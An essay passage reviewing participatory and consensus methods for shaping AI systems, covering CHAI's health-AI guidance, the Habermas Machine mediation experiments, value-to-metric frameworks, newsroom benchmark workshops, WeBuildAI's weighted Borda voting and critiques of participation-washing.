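Delphi is cheap and suits long lists and people who can't easily meet, but participants can't question each other directly. Someone who moves from a 3 to a 7 after seeing the other scores may have found the comments convincing or may just be tired of standing out. High scores also don't show that participants mean the same thing by a term. Participants at VALIDATE used "validity" in several different ways, yet the word would probably have passed a Delphi vote easily.

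### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American non-profit organisation whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. From 2023 to 2024 it ran a yearlong process to write guidance on responsible AI in health care. Elmore, Mello and colleagues (2025), who have all done work for CHAI, describe the process in *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare*.

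CHAI surveyed people from more than 100 organisations, used independent reviewers, and brought together over 60 experts, including clinicians, patient advocates, regulators, data scientists and hospital administrators. In June 2024 it released a draft framework for public comment (Sohail, 2024, *CHAI Releases Draft Responsible Health AI Framework*).

The working groups aimed for broad agreement but didn't require unanimity. If members couldn't all agree, the chairs made the final recommendation. CHAI polled stakeholders at a meeting in 2024 and found broad support for this method. Elmore and colleagues distinguish consensus, in which people come to agree about a common good, from compromise, in which they settle for a middle position without changing their minds. A chair's ruling is neither, but it allows the group to finish its document. Elmore and colleagues don't say how often the chairs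 had to rule, or on what.

Participants changed CHAI's plan, which divided the life of an AI system into stages. Experts in data engineering persuaded CHAI to add a stage for data, and other contributors later asked for an earlier design stage, so that a project would clarify its objectives before any engineering began. Both changes delayed the guide, but the second seems especially important, because the original plan had no separate step for deciding what a system was for. *Towards a Multi-Stakeholder process for developing responsible AI governance in consumer health*, which draws on a four-month process with nearly 200 participants, warns of the same mistake, "providing answers before agreeing on the questions".

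CHAI published the result as the Responsible AI Guide, with checklists for reporting. Developers and hospitals said both were too complex to adopt easily. Seeking broad agreement often causes this problem, since the simplest way to satisfy another contributor is to add another item. CHAI released the full version anyway and planned to revise it after people had used it.

The contributors were unpaid, and at least one person declined to take part because of the time required and the lack of pay. This probably skews such a group towards people whose employers let them take part during working hours.

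### Who led the coalition?

Critics of CHAI objected mainly to its leadership. Reader (2024) reported in March that Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, had told smaller firms to join if they wanted a say in the standards. Anderson said that 1,800 organisations had already signed up, and that CHAI would fail if only universities and big technology companies led it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the venture capital firm a16z and others argued that people from Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic drove CHAI's leadership, and that this would help big companies control which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress complained in June 2024 that small businesses had no guaranteed place in CHAI's governance.

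In October 2025 Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, two senior health officials in the Trump administration, joined the criticism of CHAI. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they compared its role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left CHAI soon afterwards.

Much of this criticism concerned a different project, a national network of laboratories to test AI products. CHAI was still planning the network when the first critics spoke up in 2024, but had dropped it by the time O'Neill and Makary wrote. The critics had interests too, since a16z invests in startups and the administration wanted less regulation. CHAI replied, in KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025), that its 3,000 members included startups and smaller health care providers.

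But a large membership doesn't show who has power if the chairs make the final decisions. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft led CHAI's roughly 15 working groups on particular uses of AI. Critics could test their charge by checking the guide for recommendations that only a large company can afford to follow, and the complaints about its complexity suggest that this would be worthwhile.

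CHAI's more recent concern is evidence, which agreement cannot supply. Anderson told Hughes in December 2026 that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work (*CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes, 2026).

### A language model as mediator

A language model, rather than a chair, could draft the group's statement. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on reasoned public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

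Groups usually had five people, who each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to run a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which participants also ranked. Each question took about 15 minutes.

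To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to train as its mediator. Mediators could earn a bonus if their group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, though professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

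The criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the first 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers also had people rank revised drafts, some of which used their criticisms and some of which ignored them. People gave higher ranks to the drafts that used their criticisms.

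Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues subtracted the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly as much as if one person in every five groups had changed sides. It didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Human mediators may have the same effect, because opinions converged similarly when groups preferred the human's statement.

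Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

### Later evidence and criticism

No one seems to have independently replicated these results yet, but related studies give reasons for caution. Tessler and colleagues think their method could in theory work for hundreds of people, but they tested it only on groups of up to five, and in a group of five a lone dissenter supplies a fifth of the opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions at once, and every model represented minority views less well than other views.

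Replacing the participants with software looks riskier still. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save them the time they would spend reading and writing. But in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models that replayed human discussions overstated how far the people had agreed.

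Other critics object to the Habermas Machine's design. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants write alone and never have to answer one another's arguments. The process also can't end with the group concluding that its positions are irreconcilable. The designers set the agenda too, by having a language model generate questions and removing those likely to provoke offensive comments.

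Some of these problems are easy to fix. A hospital panel could choose its own question, and members could argue in person before or after using the machine. In the experiment described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy with an AI's help and then debated it with two other people. Tessler and colleagues also note that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process is fair.

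Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* makes a criticism that is harder to answer. It argues that the designers treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked. Endorsement is a proxy for good discussion, as clicks are for informed readers, and a model trained to increase endorsement could learn to write statements that nobody objects to. For example, all five panel members could endorse the sentence "The model should find patients who need help without alarming those who don't", but the developers would still not know what threshold to set.

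People may also trust a machine's draft too readily. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have considered the system objective because they misunderstood its design. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have realised how much depended on its voting rule. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that designers could change the rule to give minorities more weight. How much weight to give them is a value choice, which the panel should make before seeing any drafts.

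### Is agreement the right aim?

Some designers don't think participants should aim for agreement at all. Their approach, agonistic design, takes its name from the Greek word for a contest and draws on political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe, who consider conflict a permanent part of politics. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with participatory design that brings stakeholders together to reach consensus.

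A shared statement can hide a conflict of interest. The Scandinavian typesetters and their employers could have agreed that new technology should produce good newspapers, but this would not have settled who kept their jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to overlook the organised factions that compete for power in politics. Oleart and Palomo (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, want democracy to rely more on mass politics and collective actors than on small selected groups. The typesetters' union was such an actor, and it could bargain as well as discuss.

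Another argument is that requiring agreement favours whoever can wait. If talks fail, things usually stay as they are, so a patient who wants a tool changed has to offer concessions, while the company that sells it can refuse. The result may look like consent. Sloane and colleagues write that in architecture and urban design, procedures for involving stakeholders often make unjust plans look legitimate.

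An agonistic workshop might have patients, doctors and managers write separate statements and say who would lose under each one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a software method that produces a set of statements to represent a group's different views, instead of one statement for everyone.

Even when a group cannot agree, the system still needs one setting. The hospital's model either flags a patient with a 20% risk or it doesn't. If the panel submits three conflicting statements, the developers or their managers will choose between them, and their choice is unlikely to help the panel's least powerful members. Tessler and colleagues go further and call agreement a prerequisite for acting collectively.

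That goes too far, since people often act together after a vote that some of them lost. The panel needs only a decision, which takes less agreement than a consensus. It could adopt the middle threshold of 15%, publish the objections, and set a date to reconsider. This would meet much of the agonists' concern, because the developers would get a number and the panel would not have to pretend that everyone supports it. It would also fit Palomo Hernández's reading of Habermas, in which people should enter a discussion willing to agree but every decision stays open to challenge.

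The agonists also give organisers good reason to distrust unanimity, especially when some members depend on others for their jobs or medical care. After a unanimous vote, an organiser could ask each member privately what they would have chosen alone.

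## How does a statement change what a model does?

A developer can easily apply the hospital panel's 15% threshold by typing the number into the software. Most of what groups write is harder to put into practice. If the panel also wants patients to be able to challenge the model's results, someone has to work out what a challenge requires, how to tell whether patients can make one, and which part of the system has to change.

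### From a word to a number

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) sets out the early steps of this work for eleven values, taken mainly from documents on AI ethics. It breaks each value into criteria, which are conditions a system should meet, and lists observable signs that the system meets them. A sign can be a number such as an error rate, a practice such as regular monitoring, or a document that explains how the system works.

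One example is an imaginary system that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance, using applicants' medical, family and employment details. Its developers want applicants to be able to contest a refusal, a value called contestability. One criterion for contestability is that people can argue against a decision. Signs that the system meets this criterion include telling applicants who is accountable for the decision, who may contest it and how the review works, and giving them a way to record a disagreement.

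Even if the developers provide all of this, they need a measurement to know whether it works. Yurrita and colleagues list no metric for contestability, but the insurer could count appeals. Suppose the system refuses anyone whose predicted chance of dying within 20 years is above 30%. Of 1,000 people it refuses, 200 appeal, and staff reverse the decision for 60 of them. Of those 60, 45 had a predicted risk between 30% and 35%, a range in which 80 people appealed.

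The insurer could respond by changing almost any part of the system:

| Part | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Refuse only above 35%, or have a person check everyone between 30% and 35% |
| Data | Correct the records that turned out to be wrong, then retrain the model |
| Training target | If the model learned from past refusals, train it on deaths instead |
| Instructions | Tell the language model that drafts refusal letters to name the facts an applicant could dispute |
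| Interface | Put the appeal form in the refusal letter |
| Evaluation | Test each new version on past appeals before using it |

The number of appeals measures only part of the value. The 800 people who didn't appeal may have accepted the decision or may not have understood the letter. The insurer could even improve its figures by hiding the appeal form, since fewer appeals would look like fewer mistakes. It would learn more if staff also reviewed a random sample of uncontested refusals.

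Yurrita and colleagues give numerical indicators for only two of their eleven values, performance and fairness. For the other nine, including privacy, transparency, human control and respect for the public interest, they list practices and documents. Some of these are still easy to check. Anyone can see whether a consent form exists, though not whether the people who signed it felt free to refuse. Respect for the public interest is harder to check, because it depends partly on whether anybody should build the system at all.

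Measurements alone can't show that a system is fair. Yurrita and colleagues leave open how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and they point out that a system with equal error rates can still be unfair if the rates are too high. But a team with a deadline will probably start with whatever it can already measure, so a group that cares about one of the other nine values should name a practice that somebody can check. Otherwise, developers may state the value without acting on it.

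Yurrita and colleagues also arrange the values in a circle, with related values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Privacy is next to security and opposite explainability. In the insurance example, some methods of explaining a decision compare the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details. The circle is useful for spotting such conflicts, but the insurer can't use it to decide which value should take priority.

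Yurrita and colleagues want developers, auditors, field experts and the people subject to the decisions to negotiate, each with information they can follow. Developers might use software that calculates how an applicant would have to differ to be accepted, while a rejected applicant needs a plain explanation of why. When Yurrita and colleagues searched for existing tools, they found plenty that help developers examine fairness but few that explain it to the people affected. They say the framework still needs testing in different settings. For now it works best as a list of prompts for a group that has values but no criteria. VALIDATE's teams used Planguage to turn values into criteria, with each team working on one value.

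### Turning journalists' values into tests

Newsrooms often use language models that another company trained. They can't change the training data or target, but they can test several models and choose between them. The usual tests are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies advertise their models' scores, but an editor can't tell from a high score on general tasks whether a model can summarise a court judgment.

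*Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop where 23 American journalists, newsroom engineers, managers and academics tried to design better tests. Some sessions were about a use of AI: extracting information from documents, searching by meaning, summarising, converting material into other formats, background research or fact-checking. Others were about a value: accuracy, transparency, confidence and uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and bias, or timeliness. Each participant attended two 90-minute sessions, working in groups of three or four. In the sessions on values, they described how the value affected their work, how an AI system could violate it, and how they would test for that.

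Participants had trouble with even the most familiar value, accuracy. Suppose reporters have 1,000 reviews of an app, of which 50 describe sexual harassment. A model that always answers "no harassment" is right about 950 of them, so it is 95% accurate but finds none of the 50. Recall, the share of the 50 that the model finds, would be a better measure for the reporters. For a tool that answers readers directly, an editor might care more about precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. Participants said the balance between the two depends on the task, and that a tool used only inside the newsroom could be less accurate than one for the public.

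Summaries raised the same problem. Length and reader engagement matter in a summary for the public, but a reporter using one for research cares more about bias and whether it names its sources. The right answer can also be hard to define, because newsrooms differ in style and participants weren't sure who should count as an expert. Editors, readers and the legal department might each judge a summary differently.

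Some values conflicted with each other or with commercial interests. Publishing faster leaves less time for checking. Telling readers that AI was used could hurt a news organisation commercially, and an outlet that admits uncertainty has to compete with others that make bolder claims. Participants also said that using a language model can undermine transparency, because nobody fully understands how it arrives at an answer.

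Finding material for the tests was difficult too. Participants preferred their own internal documents, which resemble their real work, but outsiders can't check a test that uses secret data. If a newsroom publishes the test, a technology company may train its next model on the answers, and that model's score will then mean very little.

The participants also disagreed about what to build. Some wanted one benchmark for the whole industry, which could put pressure on the companies that make the models. Many others wanted a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom write its own tests. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook with three examples, all about extracting information. They took the data from published investigations, including ones into banned goods on Amazon and reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on apps.

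Each example is an online document that mixes explanations with working code. It describes the reporting task, the data, the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and the scoring, then compares several models. A journalist can replace the prompt, the data or the list of models without rewriting the rest. The code scores accuracy by comparing a model's answers with the labels reporters assigned during the investigation. One example also tests uncertainty, using the cases where a reporter had written "unsure".

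That is a clever way to test a value that seemed hard to measure, but it works only because the reporters had recorded their doubts. Few newsrooms publish such data. Several organisations offered Li and colleagues internal material for research, but none would let them make it public. The cookbook also scores each value separately, so an editor still has to decide what to do when one model is more accurate and another is better at flagging uncertainty. Li and colleagues report no trial of the cookbook in a newsroom. Even a good test has an effect only if an editor rejects a model or rewrites a prompt because of the result.

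### A model of each participant

Developers can also use people's values without a written statement. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose a charity for each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The staff tended to pick charities that came easily to mind, so 20% of the charities got 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend charities, and had to decide how to balance the charities' needs against the volunteers' driving time.

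The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked at the charities. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary charities should receive a donation. The charities differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. An algorithm then used each person's answers to work out how much weight they gave each factor.

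Suppose a volunteer's answers imply that a charity loses one point for every 10 minutes of driving and gains two points for every 10 percentage points of local poverty. A food pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores −1 + 2 = 1. Another, 30 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty, scores −3 + 8 = 5, so the volunteer's model ranks it higher. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method treats each choice as partly random. When two scores are close, the volunteer could easily choose either charity.

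Most participants also wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people later compared their two models without knowing which was which, and ten chose the one trained on their answers. For the 14 with complete results, the trained models correctly predicted between 56% and 94% of their answers to 50 new questions. Guessing would get about 50%. One participant preferred his own rules even though they predicted his answers less well, because he thought a policy should start from principles.

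The two methods could also draw different values from the same person. One staff member thought about everyday problems such as travel time when she compared pairs of charities, but gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the trained model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. But the organisation wanted to change its practice, and a model trained on a dispatcher's habits can preserve the pattern it was supposed to correct.

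### How the models vote

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the charities that could take it. The system combines the rankings by awarding points for each place, a method called the Borda count. Here is how it works with three models and three charities:

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Model 2 | Y | X | Z |
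| Model 3 | Y | Z | X |

Charity Y gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, X gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and Z gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the system recommends Y.

This assumes that every model has an equal vote, but nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the organisation's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes, while each of the eight charity workers had 3%. If model 1 belonged to a staff member with five times the vote of each of the other two, X would get 10 + 1 + 0 = 11 points and Y would get 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. X would then win, although nobody had changed their ranking.

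Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 donations that the staff had allocated by hand in 2018. The half of the charities that received least got about 5% of the donations under the staff's choices and would have got about 20% under the system's. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median journey would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. So the organisation could apparently spread the food more evenly without asking volunteers to drive further.

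This was a simulation. In real use, the staff would see the top 12 recommendations and make the final choice, a charity might turn the food down, and a volunteer might not want the trip. Lee and colleagues compared the system with the staff's decisions and with random choice, but not with weights that a developer had picked alone. Random choice spread the donations still more evenly, though it didn't favour poorer areas. The simulation is therefore good evidence that an algorithm could improve on the old practice, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from participation.

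One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys. When she saw the volunteers' models, she realised that she might have been hearing mainly from those who complained.

### What if people reject all the choices?

In each question of the food study, participants chose which of two charities should get a donation. Their answers could not express other views, such as that the organisation should buy a van or that donors should deliver the food themselves.

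*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes this objection to systems built on people's preferences. Its example is the algorithm San Francisco used from 2011 to assign children to state schools, which combined preferences without machine learning. Parents could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied their rankings as far as the number of places allowed. The district hoped this would make access fairer and classrooms more diverse. In 2018, with schools still segregated and many families unhappy, it voted to redesign the system.

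Families could apply to any school, but they couldn't all use the choice equally because some had no car and many schools had no bus route nearby. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to find a good school. Parents couldn't make that request by ranking the existing schools. The district could have given every child their first choice without learning that some parents wanted a different set of schools.

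The rankings also depended on who parents knew and how much time they had to research schools. White, well-off parents told Robertson and Salehi that people like them strongly preferred a few schools, which tended to have more white, well-off pupils. Because preferences were divided in this way, the schools would have remained segregated even if everyone had got their first choice.

Robertson and Salehi still think preference data can build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources, and they cite the food study as an example. They suggest asking families about the rules, such as whether siblings or neighbours should have priority, as well as the results, and letting them discuss what the system is for. An organiser could also add a "neither, because..." option to every question, so that the people who run the system can read the reasons even though an algorithm can't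 use them.

### Choosing among 16,352 versions of one model

Participants can also vote on how developers build a model. Developers make many small decisions, each of which may have several defensible answers. Two versions of a model can be equally accurate overall and still give opposite predictions about the same person, so developers often can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about a hypothetical system that predicts whether an American on a low income has public health insurance. Officials might use the predictions to decide where to run information campaigns. Designing the model involved four decisions: which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data, whether to use race and sex as inputs, whether to sort incomes into bands, and whether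 to use a simple model or a more complex one. The groups can be combined in 511 ways, and the other decisions have four, four and two options, which makes 16,352 possible models, all of which Simson and colleagues built.

The 517 participants came from around the world. Most were recruited through a website for music experiments, where they also played a game of spotting AI-generated songs. For each decision, participants read a short explanation of the trade-offs and then chose an option. They could also suggest another option or say that they didn't understand, which fewer than 10% did for any decision.

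About half wanted to keep every racial and ethnic group in the data, but researchers often leave groups out to simplify their work. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data on reoffending, 38 of which excluded some groups. The most popular model overall used all the groups, all the inputs, unsorted incomes and the more complex method. It was close to the best available compromise between performance and fairness, where improving one would worsen the other.

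But the second most popular choice of groups was to use data only from White people. Simson and colleagues think the wording of the introduction may have encouraged this. The result is a strong argument against adopting whichever option wins the most votes. With another sample or a differently worded question, that option might have come first, and the model used on everyone else would have learned nothing from their records.

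Participants split almost evenly between the two measures of fairness that divided the hospital panel: whether the model finds the same share of insured people in each group, and whether its positive predictions are equally reliable across groups. Developers mainly learn from such a close vote that they need a discussion or should report both results.

Simson and colleagues suggest letting the public rule options out and letting developers choose among the rest. If participants insist on keeping every racial and ethnic group, the 511 combinations of groups fall to one and the 16,352 models to 32, which developers can then test properly. But the public can rule out only what the organisers put on the list, and nobody in this study could vote against predicting people's insurance status.

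### What gets lost between the discussion and the data

In all these methods, somebody has to turn what people say into something a computer can use. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who do this job, whom they call participation brokers. The brokers worked in universities, companies, government and non-profit organisations, on projects in several parts of the world. They recruited the participants, ran the sessions and turned the results into data or requirements.

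Several brokers said they lost people at the labelling stage, when participants sort examples into categories for the model to learn. Participants had come to talk about a problem in their community and became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to how to label each example. A person who thinks a post is offensive from a stranger but funny from a friend may have to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive", and the model will not learn that distinction.

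In the food study, a staff member said that a computer would never know that someone at one charity loves peaches and bakes pies with them. The system sorted donations only into common and uncommon types, so nobody could record this preference in a ranking. A person still made the final choice, so the organisation kept this knowledge, which a fully automatic system would have lost.

Brokers can reduce the loss by teaching participants how the data will be used. In one project, people contributed images of objects for a computer vision system. The broker explained that they should vary the place and the lighting because otherwise the system would recognise the objects only in familiar conditions. Other brokers showed participants a working model early, because few people could imagine what one might do for them. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that showing a model early can rule out the option of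 not using machine learning.

Most brokers found it hardest to involve participants while developers were building the model, and many preferred to bring participants back to evaluate it. Participants don't need to understand the mathematics to say whether a result is useful. In some projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, local experts tested the model and decided whether it was good enough to use. This gave them a clearer influence on the outcome than labelling did.

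Cooper and Zafiroglu chose projects that other researchers regarded as collaborative, and they interviewed the brokers instead of the participants. The participants might describe other losses, including some the brokers never noticed. One safeguard is to keep the original comments beside the data and show participants both. Someone who said "it depends who posted it" can then see that the condition is missing from the label and ask for a third category.

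### Has anyone measured a change in a working system?

Lee and colleagues came closest, but they replayed old donations and did not measure what happened when staff used the recommendations. Simson and colleagues trained real models for a system that nobody planned to use. Li and colleagues built a prototype test, and Yurrita and colleagues built a framework. The encyclopedia did give its chatbot a new output format, but Enni and colleagues do not report testing whether it helped readers.

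To measure the effect, 412 Food Rescue could have its staff choose alone in some weeks, see recommendations based on a developer's weights in others, and see recommendations based on the participants' weights in the rest. After several months, the organisation could compare how far volunteers drove, how much food charities turned down and how much food reached poorer areas.

If recommendations from the participants' version and the developer's version beat the staff's own choices by the same amount, the algorithm helped but the participants' weights made no difference to these results. The organisation could credit participation with better outcomes only if the participants' version did better than the developer's. It would also need to agree beforehand on what "better" means, because the participants might have chosen longer journeys on purpose to get food to people who needed it more.

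## Does taking part give people power over the system?

Participants can change what a model recommends without gaining power over the organisation that runs it. Managers at the Nordic encyclopedia may override the editors' standard, and platforms decide what counts as news, whatever a panel of journalists recommends. People have power over a system if they can decide something about it, or at least make the organisation justify overruling them.

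### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues warn machine-learning developers against "participation-washing", which they had seen in other fields. In international development, for example, powerful agencies consulted local people but manufactured their consent. A software company could do something similar by holding a workshop, ignoring what people said and then advertising the product as designed with the community.

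Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation as work" for what people do when their photos, labels and clicks become training data. They object that much of this work happens without consent, credit or pay. ImageNet, the collection of images behind many image-recognition systems, contains millions of pictures that hundreds of thousands of people took and online workers labelled. People who sort photos to prove to a website that they are human may also be labelling data.

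When organisations do ask for people's views, they often use short, one-off projects. This is participation as consultation, and it can become a formality. For example, some cities require a workshop before they approve a building project, but the experts may hold one and ignore the results.

Participation as justice would be a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, in which designers work with people instead of for them. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can build machine-learning products that are truly just this way, because of how they make money.

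Their last premise explains why. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but participation has to happen again in each place. Suppose a company consults patients at one hospital and then sells its model to 199 others. Patients at those 199 had no say, but the company can still claim that patients helped design the model.

The point about cost is persuasive because it applies even to companies with good intentions. The point about work is a separate complaint about unpaid labour, since nobody promised the person sorting photos a say in anything. Sloane and colleagues propose asking for consent, letting people opt out and offering to pay them. They argue from examples and don't count how often companies mislead people.

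### Arnstein's ladder

Many researchers judge participation by Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks public involvement by how much power it gives citizens. Arnstein published it in 1969, during conflict over civil rights and the rebuilding of American cities. The lowest rungs are non-participation, in which officials only try to win people over. The middle rungs are tokenism, in which people may receive information or give opinions but can't make anyone act on their opinions. On the top rungs, citizens share the decisions or make them, up to full "citizen control".

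On the invented news site, a public meeting where managers explain why the ranking is good would be near the bottom of the ladder. A survey about two layouts would be in the middle. A committee that had to approve any change to the training target would be near the top if residents held half the seats. A quick way to place an exercise is to ask what happens when participants and managers disagree.

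Delgado and colleagues use a similar scale for AI projects, with four levels: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. They don't think every project should aim for ownership, but they want organisers to say in advance how much authority participants will have.

### Who could choose the question, change the model or stop it?

Delgado and colleagues applied this scale to the 80 research projects and found that participants had a say in the screens people would use but seldom in anything more fundamental.

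| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of how the researchers chose the projects. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a project whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting. The figures for scope and for the model don't have this problem, because they cover choices that every project had to make, such as where to set a threshold. In nine projects out of ten, participants had no part in those choices.

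Most projects also asked people only once. Of the 68 that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-playing to learn what people valued, 57 had a single round. None of the 80 projects had participants discuss early on how the process should work or what their role should be.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and many had wanted to do more. One had to "fight more with management" because the company's leaders set its targets. Academics needed to publish quickly and couldn't count on funding for a long relationship. Often they could discuss with participants how to use AI, but not whether to use it.

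Some interviewees defended limited participation. One said that "participatory" often means two hours of someone's time, but that this is "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits participants, strengthens people who already have power, or replaces something more serious. Both can be right. A two-hour session is worthwhile if people help to fix a confusing screen and the organisers describe it that way, but it does harm if a company later cites it as the community's approval.

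Other projects saved time by having substitutes stand in for the people concerned. Actors played patients in the design of a health chatbot, and teachers represented children in the design of a robot. One interviewee recruited colleagues whose backgrounds resembled those of the intended users, but admitted that people who work at a technology company are unusual. These substitutes may know a lot, but the people they represented had not chosen them.

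### Who gets invited?

In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leaders chose the participants. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. Recruiters mostly went through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and all five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew.

Recruiting through a charity is practical because it may already have a community's trust when a university doesn't. One interviewee said that researchers inherit the consequences of whatever their university has done to local people in the past. But recruiting this way also narrows the group. The same interviewee deliberately approached strangers, because staying with existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests", but many of the strangers never replied.

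The people who are hardest to reach may be the ones with the most at stake. Another interviewee left out a whole group, with regret, because including it could have added years to the study, mostly for ethics approval and other logistics. Some projects left out people whose link to the system was indirect, such as patients when the tool was for health workers. The stroke project VALIDATE also included no stroke patients. Kim and colleagues found their interviewees through their own networks and interviewed no community groups, which might have described the partnerships less favorably.

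Other people affect a system, or are affected by it, without any agreement that gives them a place in the process. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) call these people secondary stakeholders. They interviewed 12 of them, including data workers, activists and developers. A volunteer who moderated an online community knew that companies were training language models on its discussions. She could accept this or leave a community she cared about. A paid moderator had agreed to work that her employer called "slightly challenging", but it included watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

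Ajmani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder for such people. In their version, people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have agency, which means being able to shape what happens. Most of the data workers were stuck on the first two rungs. A workshop can't help much here, because a model may learn from the writing of millions of people. The study's interviewees suggested that platforms should use people's data only if those people opt in, but one pointed out that companies have no reason to do this unless the law requires it.

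### Time, pay and rank

People who are invited may still lack the time or money to take part. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a local newsroom in continental Europe about AI. Eight said they would take part only on certain conditions. One thought that giving feedback to software companies "is extra work and should be compensated". Another was always on call and couldn't find time even for a training course. As with CHAI's unpaid contributors, a newsroom that offers neither pay nor time will mostly hear from people who can spare the hours.

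Most of these journalists wanted a say in the rules on which uses are allowed, who decides, and what happens when something goes wrong. They were less interested in helping to design software. The newsroom's director also wanted staff to discuss such questions, but without formal documents. That may suit a small office where everyone talks, but it also favours the director, because a reporter who later disagrees with an editor will have no written rule to point to.

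The people who answer for a system's mistakes may not control it. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 publications and other records, mostly on AI and journalism. They conclude that journalists are still formally accountable for what they publish but have less control over how it is produced, and that suppliers and platforms are gaining power over newsrooms.

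### Objections that don't fit the form

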